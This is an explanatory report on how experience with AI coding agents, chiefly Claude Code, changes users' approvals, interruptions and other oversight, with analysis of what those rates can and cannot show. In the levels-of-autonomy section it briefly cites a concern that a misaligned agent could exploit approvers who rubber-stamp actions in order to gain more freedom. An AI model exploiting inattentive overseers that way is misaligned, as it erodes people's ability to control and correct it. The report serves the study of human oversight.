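# How experience with AI agents changes the way people oversee them

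## What it means to oversee an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands or editing files, over several steps. A coding agent, for example, opens a program's files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails, whereas a chatbot suggests code for the user to paste in. Software engineers were the first to use agents at scale, which is why much of the evidence about overseeing agents comes from coding. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls (single actions through a tool) made through its public programming interface.

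*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when a risk calls for it. The paper judges oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Monitoring and intervention can each fail separately. An overseer may never receive the crucial information, or may misread it. An overseer may also understand the problem but lack the authority, skill or time to act.

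### One task, from instruction to merged change

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make an online shop show refunds on customers' monthly statements. Their whole exchange, from the first instruction to the end, is a session. A turn is the work the agent does after a user message until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. A typical session has about four turns of around ten actions each, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of some 400,000 sessions.

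The developer can set permissions before typing the instruction. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's documentation, describes a Manual mode in which the agent reads files freely but has to ask before most edits, commands and network connections. Other modes let it edit project files, or do nearly everything, without asking. The developer can also add rules that block particular tools or commands in every mode. Developers vary in how much they set up in advance. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another had hardly changed the default settings.

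Plan review comes next. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the code and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source until the developer approves. The developer can accept the plan, rewrite it or send it back. If the plan counts cancelled orders as refunds, a one-sentence correction at this stage can prevent a rewrite later. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it).

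Once the agent starts on the code, the developer may face permission prompts, which ask them to allow or refuse each action before the agent takes it. With auto-approve, the agent acts without asking each time. Switching is easy because, in recent versions of Claude Code, the prompt for a shell command can include an option that allows the command and also puts the whole session in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage or the release of code to a live service. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March, the product still asked about every file write and command by default. By September, auto mode was the default on most of the company's subscription plans, so new users may now start without the per-action prompts that experienced users in 2025 chose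 to turn off.

The developer can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, which means stopping it partway through a turn. There is often little to watch, since Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, although by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely monitored their agents live. They reacted to indirect signs, such as a run taking unusually long. Some found that correcting the agent midway did not work, so they had to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

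Sometimes the agent stops on its own, for example to ask whether a partial refund needs its own line on the statement. In Anthropic's sample, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought confirmation before an action in 11%. Answering is also oversight, but the agent decides when to ask, and it won't ask if it has misread the task without registering any doubt. Auto mode reduces these questions as well as permission prompts, because it also encourages the agent to continue without asking.

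The finished code usually reaches other people as a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. A reviewer reads the altered lines, runs tests and perhaps opens a sample statement. GitHub, which hosts code for many software teams, offers its own agent, called Copilot. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the user who gave Copilot the task, so someone else has to review the change. GitHub has also begun to let teams hand some of this oversight to software. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators drop the human approval otherwise required before automated tests run on the agent's changes. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that, when turned on, lets an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number.

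People can still audit the agent's work after the merge, using logs of its session to reconstruct what it did. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people look for patterns across many tasks and change the system or how it is used. In a March audit, the team might discover that the shop's statements have been wrong since January. That is too late for the customers who received them, but the team can add a test or tighten the agent's permissions before the next job.

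### Levels of autonomy

A developer who uses some of these points and skips others is choosing a role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without user involvement, and they name five levels after what is left for the user to do:

- An **operator** does the planning and calls on the agent for particular pieces of work.
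- A **collaborator** shares both planning and execution with the agent, and can take over at any time.
- A **consultant** leaves most of the work to the agent and supplies expertise and preferences when it asks.
- An **approver** hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential.
- An **observer** can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else.

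Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a decision for the agent's developers. In a product like Claude Code, the user also makes much of that decision, sometimes several times in an afternoon, acting as a consultant while the plan is under discussion and as something close to an approver once the edits begin.

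Oversight can fail differently in each role. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged approvers may rubber-stamp actions they have not considered, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this habit to gain more freedom. When users are observers, small errors can compound over many steps with nobody in a position to correct them.

### Two accounts of what experience does

People's role changes as they get used to an agent, and there are two rival accounts of what that change is.

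On one account, people shift with experience from routinely approving actions to intervening when needed. Beginners approve each edit because the product prompts them to and because they cannot yet tell risky steps from harmless ones. Experienced users know which tasks the agent tends to get wrong, so they watch those closely and let the rest run. Anthropic favours this reading, partly because longer-standing users of Claude Code both auto-approve more and interrupt more. It concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety.

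The rival account is that experience makes people stop checking. Each success makes the next check seem less worthwhile, until the user accepts work without examining it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard this from several of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me*. One had checked the system's work at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises the same concern about automated systems in general, noting that people can rely too heavily on their output and overlook errors, especially when the system is highly reliable.

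Both accounts predict that experienced users will answer fewer permission prompts, so a fall in prompts answered doesn't show which account is right. They differ on how often users will catch the agent's mistakes. If people have learned where to look, they should catch serious faults at least as often as before, with less effort. If they have merely stopped looking, they should miss more faults. The answer might also depend on the type of fault, since a statement that adds up the wrong orders is harder to notice than a crashed program.

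### Three things called experience

"Experience" is ambiguous. It can mean how many prompts, turns or tasks a person has already been through in a session. In a typical session of four turns with ten actions each, a user who had to approve every action would answer about forty requests (somewhat fewer in practice, since reading files needs no permission), and may pay less attention to the fortieth than to the first.

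Experience can also mean tenure, or how long or how often someone has used a given agent. Researchers usually count tenure in sessions, and it is the kind of experience that is easiest to see in a company's usage records.

Domain expertise is knowledge of the work the agent is doing. Anthropic treats it as specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong.

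These need not all affect oversight in the same way, and in a laboratory study they did not. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each work on six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a fault that no failed test or error message reveals. Participants with more Python skill fixed more of these defects, but those with more experience of agent tools did no better than the rest. Participants also improved within the session, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. However, they saw the results of their first-round work before the second round, so the gain may be due as much to feedback as to practice.

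### Catches, false alarms and base rates

Settling any of this requires a measure of success. The catch rate is the share of faulty actions or outputs that the overseer stops or corrects. The false alarm rate is the share of sound ones that the overseer stops anyway. The base rate is how common faults are to begin with. Imagine three people who each oversee 1,000 actions, of which 20 are faulty, a base rate of 2%:

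| Overseer | Actions stopped | Approval rate | Faulty actions stopped (of 20) | Catch rate | Sound actions stopped (of 980) | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 95% | 16 | 80% | 34 | 3.5% |
| Ben | 50 | 95% | 1 | 5% | 49 | 5% |
| Chloe | 200 | 80% | 18 | 90% | 182 | 18.6% |

Ana and Ben have the same approval rate and step in equally often, but Ben does no better than if he stopped actions at random. A log of approvals would not show this difference. Chloe has the highest catch rate, but she also stops nearly a fifth of the sound work, and anyone could reach a 100% catch rate by refusing everything.

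Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the two things mixed together here. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion (*c*) is how much evidence a person wants before acting (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026). With *H* for the catch rate, *F* for the false alarm rate and *z* for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Ana's *d′* is about 2.7, Chloe's 2.2 and Ben's zero. Chloe catches more than Ana because she is readier to stop actions (her *c* is about −0.2 against Ana's 0.5), even though she is slightly worse at telling good ones from bad. Experience could alter either quantity. Users will miss more if they become more trusting or less perceptive, but the two problems need different remedies.

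The less often an agent errs, the more often a careful overseer finds that stopping it was unnecessary. Of Ana's 50 stops, 16 were justified, or about one in three. If she had a better agent that erred in 2 actions per 1,000, and her skill and caution stayed the same, only about one stop in 23 would be justified. She would be no worse an overseer, but nearly every time she stepped in, she would learn that she hadn't needed to. That would give her a reason to check less, perhaps a good one if the remaining faults were trivial, but a bad one if one of them deleted the shop's order history. A catch rate that counts every fault alike does not reflect this difference, which is why severity belongs in Gaube and colleagues' definition of effective oversight.

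The amount of oversight matters because checking takes time and people can't catch faults in work they don't examine. But the amount of oversight and people's own impressions of it are both poor guides to results. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how carefully and successfully people think they checked), behavioural oversight (the inspecting and testing they visibly did) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the fault). Participants left a silent defect unresolved in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

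A catch rate is also harder to obtain than an approval rate, because it requires knowing how many faults there were, including those that everyone missed. Ordinary usage records don't include that number, so researchers plant known faults, called seeded errors, and record how many of them people find.

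## How approvals and interruptions change as users gain experience

Usage records cover far more people than any experiment and show what users do on their own projects, but they can't show what share of agents' mistakes users catch. The main source on how oversight changes with experience is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026 after analysing millions of interactions between people and agents.

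### What Anthropic measured

The study uses data from Claude's public programming interface and from Claude Code. The interface, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude, covers thousands of customers. Anthropic cannot reliably link one request to the next there, so it analysed a random sample of 998,481 single tool calls, in which agents that make many calls per job count for more. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a whole session and relate it to how long the user has had the product. The findings about tenure therefore all come from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software work.

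Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' conversations, so Claude answered set questions about each interaction, and the researchers saw totals and short descriptions of similar answers. Some results, such as turn length, are direct measurements, while others, such as task complexity or why a user interrupted, are Claude's judgements.

A session counts as fully auto-approved if the agent ran without any manual approval. The interruption rate is the share of turns that the user cut short. The study measures tenure in sessions, and its tenure curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared five months later, so the experienced users in this sample are people who used Claude Code very heavily for a few months. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged roughly five a day or more.

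### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval. By 750 sessions the share had passed 40%, though users still approved some actions manually in more than half of their sessions. The rise was gradual, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily.

Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The rate may be levelling off among the most experienced users, but there are too few of them to be sure. The Decoder's news report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, emphasized that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in.

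The two trends can be consistent, because refusing a prompt and interrupting a turn can both stop an unwanted action. If the agent building the refund statement is about to edit the wrong file, a developer who approves each edit can refuse it at the prompt without interrupting, whereas a developer who has turned the prompts off can stop it only by noticing it and halting the agent. New users began with the prompts, which were still the default at the time of the study.

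Anthropic also found that the longest turns grew between late September and early January. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median barely changed. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that trust among heavy users contributed, along with more ambitious tasks and a better product. But Anthropic measured this trend by date, and the group of users changed over time. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, during a period when the number of Claude Code users doubled.

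### Why users stop the agent, and why it stops itself

To find out what lay behind the interruptions, Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 of them, together with 500,000 completed turns, and group the reasons. The most common were these:

| Why users interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
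| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before an action | 11% |

In the largest group of interruptions, users added context or corrected the agent. These interruptions come closest to catching faults, but some of them supplied facts the user had forgotten to mention. Many of the others had little to do with faults. For example, a developer who stops the agent to run the shop's tests themselves may be quite happy with its work.

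The table combines users of all experience levels. If the mix of reasons were the same at every level, new users would interrupt to give context or corrections in about 1.6% of turns, and experienced users in about 2.9%. But experienced users might instead interrupt more because they are quicker to stop a slow agent, or to take over once they have what they need. We can't tell from the published reasons which explanation is right.

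Some of the labels may also be guesses, since users don't have to explain why they stop the agent. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), which includes guidance on this type of analysis, warns that when Claude has to give an answer about every conversation, it will give one even when the conversation contains little evidence for it.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. Anthropic regards this as evidence that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

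### Simple and complex tasks

In the data from the programming interface, human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Complex tasks involve more steps, which makes approving each one less practical, however experienced the user is. Complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant agents more independence. The second explanation is a conjecture, because Anthropic cannot measure how long people have been using its API.

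Both percentages are probably too high. When Anthropic checked the classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. A transcript can contain a person's words even though that person isn't directing the agent, such as when an agent moderates a message that someone posted. The classifications can also miss human oversight, since a customer may review an agent's work later, somewhere Anthropic cannot see.

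Most of this activity carried little risk. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Less involvement may therefore be reasonable in many of these cases, though agents have more chances to make mistakes on complex tasks.

### The record of Anthropic's own staff

Anthropic's employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same period, the success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, by Claude's own assessment of the sessions. Anthropic concludes that its staff were giving Claude more autonomy and getting better results while needing to step in less.

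This fall among staff does not contradict the rise in interruptions among outside users. The staff figure compares different months, during which both the models and their users improved, while the figure for outside users compares people with different amounts of practice. The staff figure also counts interventions per session, which can fall simply because sessions contain fewer turns. The figure for outside users is a rate per turn, so shorter sessions alone would not lower it.

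Interventions could fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes or because the staff let more mistakes through. The doubled success rate makes the first explanation more plausible, at least for mistakes that would have caused tasks to fail.

### Standing permissions

Besides turning on full auto-approval, users can reduce the number of prompts they answer in other ways. A developer who is tired of approving test runs can write an allow-rule, a line in a settings file that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. They can also click "don't ask again" when a prompt appears, or start the session in bypass mode, which removes nearly all the checks.

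These shortcuts were common by mid-2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As of June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

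How much such a rule allows depends on its wording. A rule that permits one test command is narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% of users had allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. A rule for the Python interpreter, for example, lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. Anthropic considers such rules equivalent in practice to allowing everything, and auto mode ignores them.

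"Don't ask again" can be narrower than bypass mode. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule saved from a prompt covers only what that option named, and permission to modify files lasts only until the session ends. The 62% figure therefore groups a user who once chose "Don't ask again" for a harmless command with one who works in bypass mode every day. Because it counts anyone who has ever done either, it would also tend to rise with tenure even if people's habits stayed the same.

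The June figures are not broken down by tenure, but they affect how to read the February ones. A session with a single manual approval does not count as fully auto-approved, even if standing rules allowed a hundred other commands. The share of fully auto-approved sessions may therefore understate how many individual decisions users have given up. Anthropic published the June figures, along with a 97% approval rate for the remaining prompts, to argue that an automated permission check should replace those prompts.

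### Sessions recorded outside Anthropic

The best public comparison is Stanford University's *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users between January and September 2026. The users were open-source developers who had installed a tool that logs their sessions and publishes the logs next to their code. They worked with several agents, including OpenAI's Codex, but *SWE-chat* calculated oversight rates only from Claude Code sessions so that the rates could be compared with Anthropic's.

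Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for beginners. Far more often, they waited until the agent had finished and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Baumann and colleagues call this pushback, and it followed 45.7% of turns. For example, a developer who reads the finished refund code and replies that it has counted cancelled orders is pushing back, but an interruption rate would not include that correction. If the same holds among Claude Code users generally, Anthropic's interruption curve covers a small part of users' corrections.

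The pushback figure is approximate. A small language model labelled the messages, and in a test on 100 examples it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Some of the "user" messages may also not have come from users. *RealSWE* (2026) reviewed the opening requests in an earlier release of the dataset and found that more than half were text that an agent or tool had inserted as the user's message.

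In 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, the agent had just finished a plan and asked to proceed, an action that made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Many interruptions therefore came before the agent had changed any code, and they worked much like a plan review.

Interruptions and pushback stayed roughly stable from January to September, even as users had the agent write more of their code. Sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the paper calls vibe coding, rose from under 20% of all sessions in February to over 50% in later months. Users pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others. They also kept more of the agent's code, 65% of the lines it wrote, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could reflect either better code or less scrutiny. Despite the similar rates of pushback, an automated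 scanner found about three times as many new security weaknesses per line in vibe-coded changes as in changes that users and the agent wrote together.

Stable rates over nine months don't show whether individual users changed as they gained experience. New people kept joining, and the number of code repositories in the dataset grew from 205 in April to 707 in September, so the average could hide changes within individual users. Baumann and colleagues do not report how the rates vary with a user's experience. The dataset also omits sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, because the tool publishes logs only with committed code. Those sessions probably include some of the most decisive rejections.

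*AI Agent Autonomy*, by the engineering-analytics firm Jellyfish, combined Claude Code records from client companies with their GitHub activity. It defined supervision as the share of a turn's time in which a human was actively involved, and called anything up to 30% low. Supervision was low in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length and in 83% of the longest 0.1%. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that humans are less involved in complex tasks, but part of the pattern arises because a turn ends when a human steps in. Jellyfish also could not distinguish users who interrupted the agent from those who gave it more information.

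| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues | Jellyfish Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| People observed | Claude Code users generally | Open-source developers who publish their logs | Staff of client companies |
| Length exceeded by one turn in 1,000 | Over 45 minutes in early January | 55 minutes | About 90 minutes by late April |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5%, rising to about 9% with tenure | 4.5% | Not separable |
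| Turns in which the agent asked a question | More than users interrupted | About 3% | Not reported |
| Results by tenure | Yes | No | No |

Across the datasets, users interrupt only a small minority of turns, and a few turns run for a very long time. But Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while in the Stanford data it asked less often. Part of this difference may come from how the agent's questions were counted. Baumann and colleagues give Claude Code's dedicated question tool as an example of the agent stopping to ask, and a count based on that tool might miss questions written as ordinary text at the end of a turn. The difference matters because Anthropic considers the agent's own stops an important kind of oversight, alongside permission systems and human supervision.

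### Evidence from Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users had started a conversation with one agent while another was still running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Someone running several agents cannot watch them all continuously, so this habit pushes people towards reviewing finished work. Cursor groups users by how much text their agents process rather than by experience, so a heavy user may be quite new. The figures also do not cover approvals or interruptions.

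In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that among Cursor users, more experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. According to a summary by Plushcap, acceptance rates were 6% higher for each standard deviation of experience, which is roughly the gap between an average developer and one with more experience than five in six of the others.

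Sarkar measures experience in years of work, which is closer to domain expertise than to time spent using an agent. The result points in the same direction as Anthropic's finding on auto-approval, but a senior engineer in Sarkar's sample may have been using Cursor's agent for only a week.

Senior developers may accept more because they ask for better-defined work. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter account of the study, reports that with each standard deviation of work experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send the agent a planning message before it wrote any code. Users who planned first also had higher acceptance rates. Plushcap's summary suggests that senior developers may also accept more because they can judge the code more confidently. Either explanation would fit the idea that experience improves oversight,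 but acceptance rates don't show whether the accepted code was good or a confident reader let bad code through.

### How much of the evidence is independent

Little of this evidence is fully independent of the companies that sell agents. Baumann and colleagues have the most independent of these datasets because they gathered the data themselves and released it for others to check, although about 16% of the sessions come from the code repository of Entire, the company behind the logging tool. Sarkar is an academic, but he studied one company's customers. Cursor partnered with him on a later study of 500 companies, which Melas-Kyriazi describes in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*. Other large datasets address different questions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* linked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers to records of their AI use, and measured how much they produced.

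The interruption and supervision rates from Anthropic, Stanford and Jellyfish also describe a single product, Claude Code. Agreement between them makes it less likely that Anthropic miscounted, but it doesn't show that users of other agents behave the same way.

Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that a handful of companies hold the data on how people use AI, and described a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude usage. One of them, the non-profit evaluator METR, received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations and is using them to estimate how much time agents save. The outside researchers saw only grouped results, and each study drew its own random sample from a fixed period, so the pilot could not follow the same users as they gained experience. The finding that interruptions rise with tenure still rests on a single analysis that a company did of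 its own product.

### Anthropic's interpretation

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approvals and interruptions as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. On this view, more frequent interruptions are evidence that people who no longer approve each action are still paying attention.

This is an inference, because the study recorded when users stopped the agent, but not whether they were watching the rest of the time or whether they stopped it at the right moments. Anthropic lists other explanations in a footnote. Claude Code's default settings steered new users towards approving each action, which may explain part of the shift. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which require more human input.

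Some evidence supports the explanation based on harder tasks. In its March 2026 report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic found that people with longer tenure attempted higher-value tasks and were also more likely to get successful responses. The February study found that users interrupted more as tasks became more complex. Interruptions could therefore rise with tenure even if nobody watched more closely. Comparing new and experienced users on equally difficult tasks would help separate the two explanations, but the published curves do not adjust for difficulty.

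Anthropic first writes that the higher interruption rate "may also reflect active monitoring", and a few paragraphs later that the rate "indicates some form of active monitoring". The data justify only the weaker claim. Experienced users as a group are unlikely to simply walk away, because people who had done so would have no occasion to interrupt, but the data don't show how much of the agent's work those users examine.

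## What approval and interruption rates can and cannot show

Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, but a turn may contain one edit or a hundred. When people give the agent bigger jobs, each turn contains more actions and more possible mistakes. So the comparison between experienced users' and beginners' interruption rates depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.

### Turns, actions and sessions

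In its June 2026 analysis of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that each user message set off about five actions in novice sessions and about 12 in expert ones. Suppose that new and long-standing users differ in the same way:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 5% | 9% |
| Actions per turn (assumed) | 5 | 12 |
| Actions in 100 turns | 500 | 1,200 |
| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1.0 | 0.75 |

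The experienced users interrupt 80% more often per turn and 25% less often per action. The per-action figure is only an illustration, because the action counts come from sessions sorted by the user's domain expertise, while the interruption rates come from users sorted by tenure.

Since the interruption rate per turn rose 1.8-fold, the rate per action falls only if the number of actions per turn grows by more than that. The raw gap between novice and expert sessions is large enough, at 2.4-fold. But when Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up its five-point expertise scale added only 9% more actions. Four such steps add about 41%, which would turn five actions into seven. Interruptions would then rise from 1.0 to about 1.3 per 100 actions. The adjusted gap is closer to the effect of expertise itself, but the raw gap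 better reflects how much activity experienced users have to monitor, because their jobs contain more steps.

Even a rate per action doesn't account for the number of faults. If 2% of actions are faulty in both groups, 100 turns contain 10 faults for new users and 24 for experienced users. If every interruption caught a different fault, interruptions would catch at most 50% of the faults for new users and 37.5% for experienced users.

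Researchers and companies do not all measure interruptions the same way. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides the number of interventions by the total number of actions. It counts an unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, and separately measures how many steps the human took and whether the agent got control back. Those two measures distinguish a user who corrects one click from a user who takes over for good. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode lead to at least one interruption, but by this it means that the software interrupts the user to ask for a decision.

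Studies also disagree on whether a rise or a fall in interventions is good. *Wink* (2026) describes a live experiment in which some working engineers used a coding agent with an added system for correcting its own misbehaviour. Their interventions per session fell by 4.2%, which the paper treats as a success because the agent needed less human correction. The share of tool calls that failed also fell, from 5.29% to 5.07%, so the agent probably was working better, though failed calls are an easy kind of error to notice. Anthropic also welcomed a fall in interventions per session among its own staff, but it took a rise in interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both readings may be right, but if either a rise or a fall can be a good sign, the rate alone cannot show whether oversight is working.

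### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Approval rates have a similar weakness. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben had the same approval rate but catch rates of 80% and 5%. At Claude Code's approval rate of 97%, catch rates could differ even more. If five of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous actions, one reviewer who refuses 30 prompts may stop all five, while another who also refuses 30 stops none.

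If *b* is the share of prompts that are dangerous, and *H* and *F* are again the catch and false alarm rates, the share of prompts refused is *bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*. When *b* is small, the first term adds little to the total. If Dana stopped catching anything dangerous but went on refusing sound actions as before, her refusals would drop from 30 to 25 and her approval rate would rise from 97% to 97.5%, a change too small to notice on a usage chart. The approval rate limits the catch rate only when dangerous actions outnumber refusals. For example, if 60 of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, 30 refusals could stop at most half of them.

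Anthropic argues that a 97% approval rate suggests many users approve prompts reflexively, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of those, which weakens the argument. Better evidence of reflexive approval comes from an experiment in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands and testers caught 13.6% of them.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests, and suggests that this is because users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, such as its scope, the order of its steps or its choice of library, and they may reject it just to ask for a second draft. If about 40% of plans and 3% of requested actions needed changing, users who examined both equally closely would reject them at about these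 rates.

Experience also changes which prompts people see. If a user gets 100 prompts, 90 for running tests and 10 for riskier commands, and refuses three of the risky ones, the approval rate is 97%. If the user then writes an allow-rule for the tests and judges the other commands as before, the rate falls to 70%. A user who turns off every prompt is no longer counted in the statistic.

A recorded approval doesn't show how the user decided. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that showing people a prompt does not ensure they understand the request or think through its consequences. It found no previous study of how developers decide on individual requests from coding agents.

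### Other ways to get the same curves

A tenure curve compares people who have had a lot of practice with people who have had little. It shows the effect of practice only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and there are at least five reasons to doubt that they are. Anthropic raised some of them in the February study:

| Explanation | How it could make a curve rise | In the February 2026 study |
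|---|---|---|
| People who dislike the tool leave | Those who remain may always have behaved differently | Not mentioned |
| Early and late adopters differ | Only early, heavy users can have reached high session counts | A changing user base is mentioned for turn length, not for tenure |
| Tasks get harder | Harder work needs more human input | Conceded for interruptions, in a footnote |
| Models and the product improve | Later sessions use an agent that people can leave alone for longer | Raised for turn length, not for tenure |
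| Everyone starts on manual approval | Users take time to find and change the setting | Conceded in the main text and a footnote |

The whole rise in interruptions could come from some users leaving. Suppose a fifth of new users interrupt 13% of turns and the rest interrupt 3%, for an average of 5%. If the frequent interrupters are more likely to stay, and make up three-fifths of those who reach 750 sessions, the average there is 9%, even though nobody has changed how often they interrupt. How many people leave, and which ones, is unknown, but struggling users do seem more likely to give up. Anthropic found that, among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of the others.

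The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with everyone else. It warns of survivorship bias, because the data leave out people who signed up a year ago and no longer use Claude, and notes that early adopters may simply be more technical. The longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The gap was three points when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow task, and four after further controls for model, use case and country. Such controls can account for differences in tasks, but not for the absence of people who stopped using Claude.

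The February curves include only people who had signed up in the previous five months, so sessions by more experienced users also tend to be later ones. A user could reach a tenth session at any time in that period, but could reach a 750th only late in it, when the models were newer.

The work was changing over those months too. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, while operating software, which includes releasing code and running live systems, grew from 14% to 21%. Anthropic estimates, using freelance prices as a rough guide, that the value of the average session rose by 27%. New models can also change behaviour quickly. Jellyfish Research found that the longest turns rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Claude Opus 4.7, then settled near 90. Users may have been testing what the new model could do. This kind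 of learning starts again with each release, so it does not closely follow tenure.

Of the five, default settings are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that trust builds steadily. Suppose 45% of users would have preferred auto-approval from their first day, but some found the setting in a week and others in three months. Auto-approval would climb smoothly towards 45% even if nobody's trust changed. Others may switch because they are tired of clicking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that frequent prompts lead to "approval fatigue", which users escape by isolating the agent in a sandbox or skipping permissions. The auto-approval rate alone can't show whether users switched out of trust or irritation.

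On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans but left it optional at first on Enterprise plans. This difference offers a partial test. If beginners on individual and Team plans soon behaved like experienced users, and Enterprise beginners did not, the setting would account for much of what looks like learning. Companies differ from individuals in other ways, so the test would have to compare how much each group's behavior changed from before August to after.

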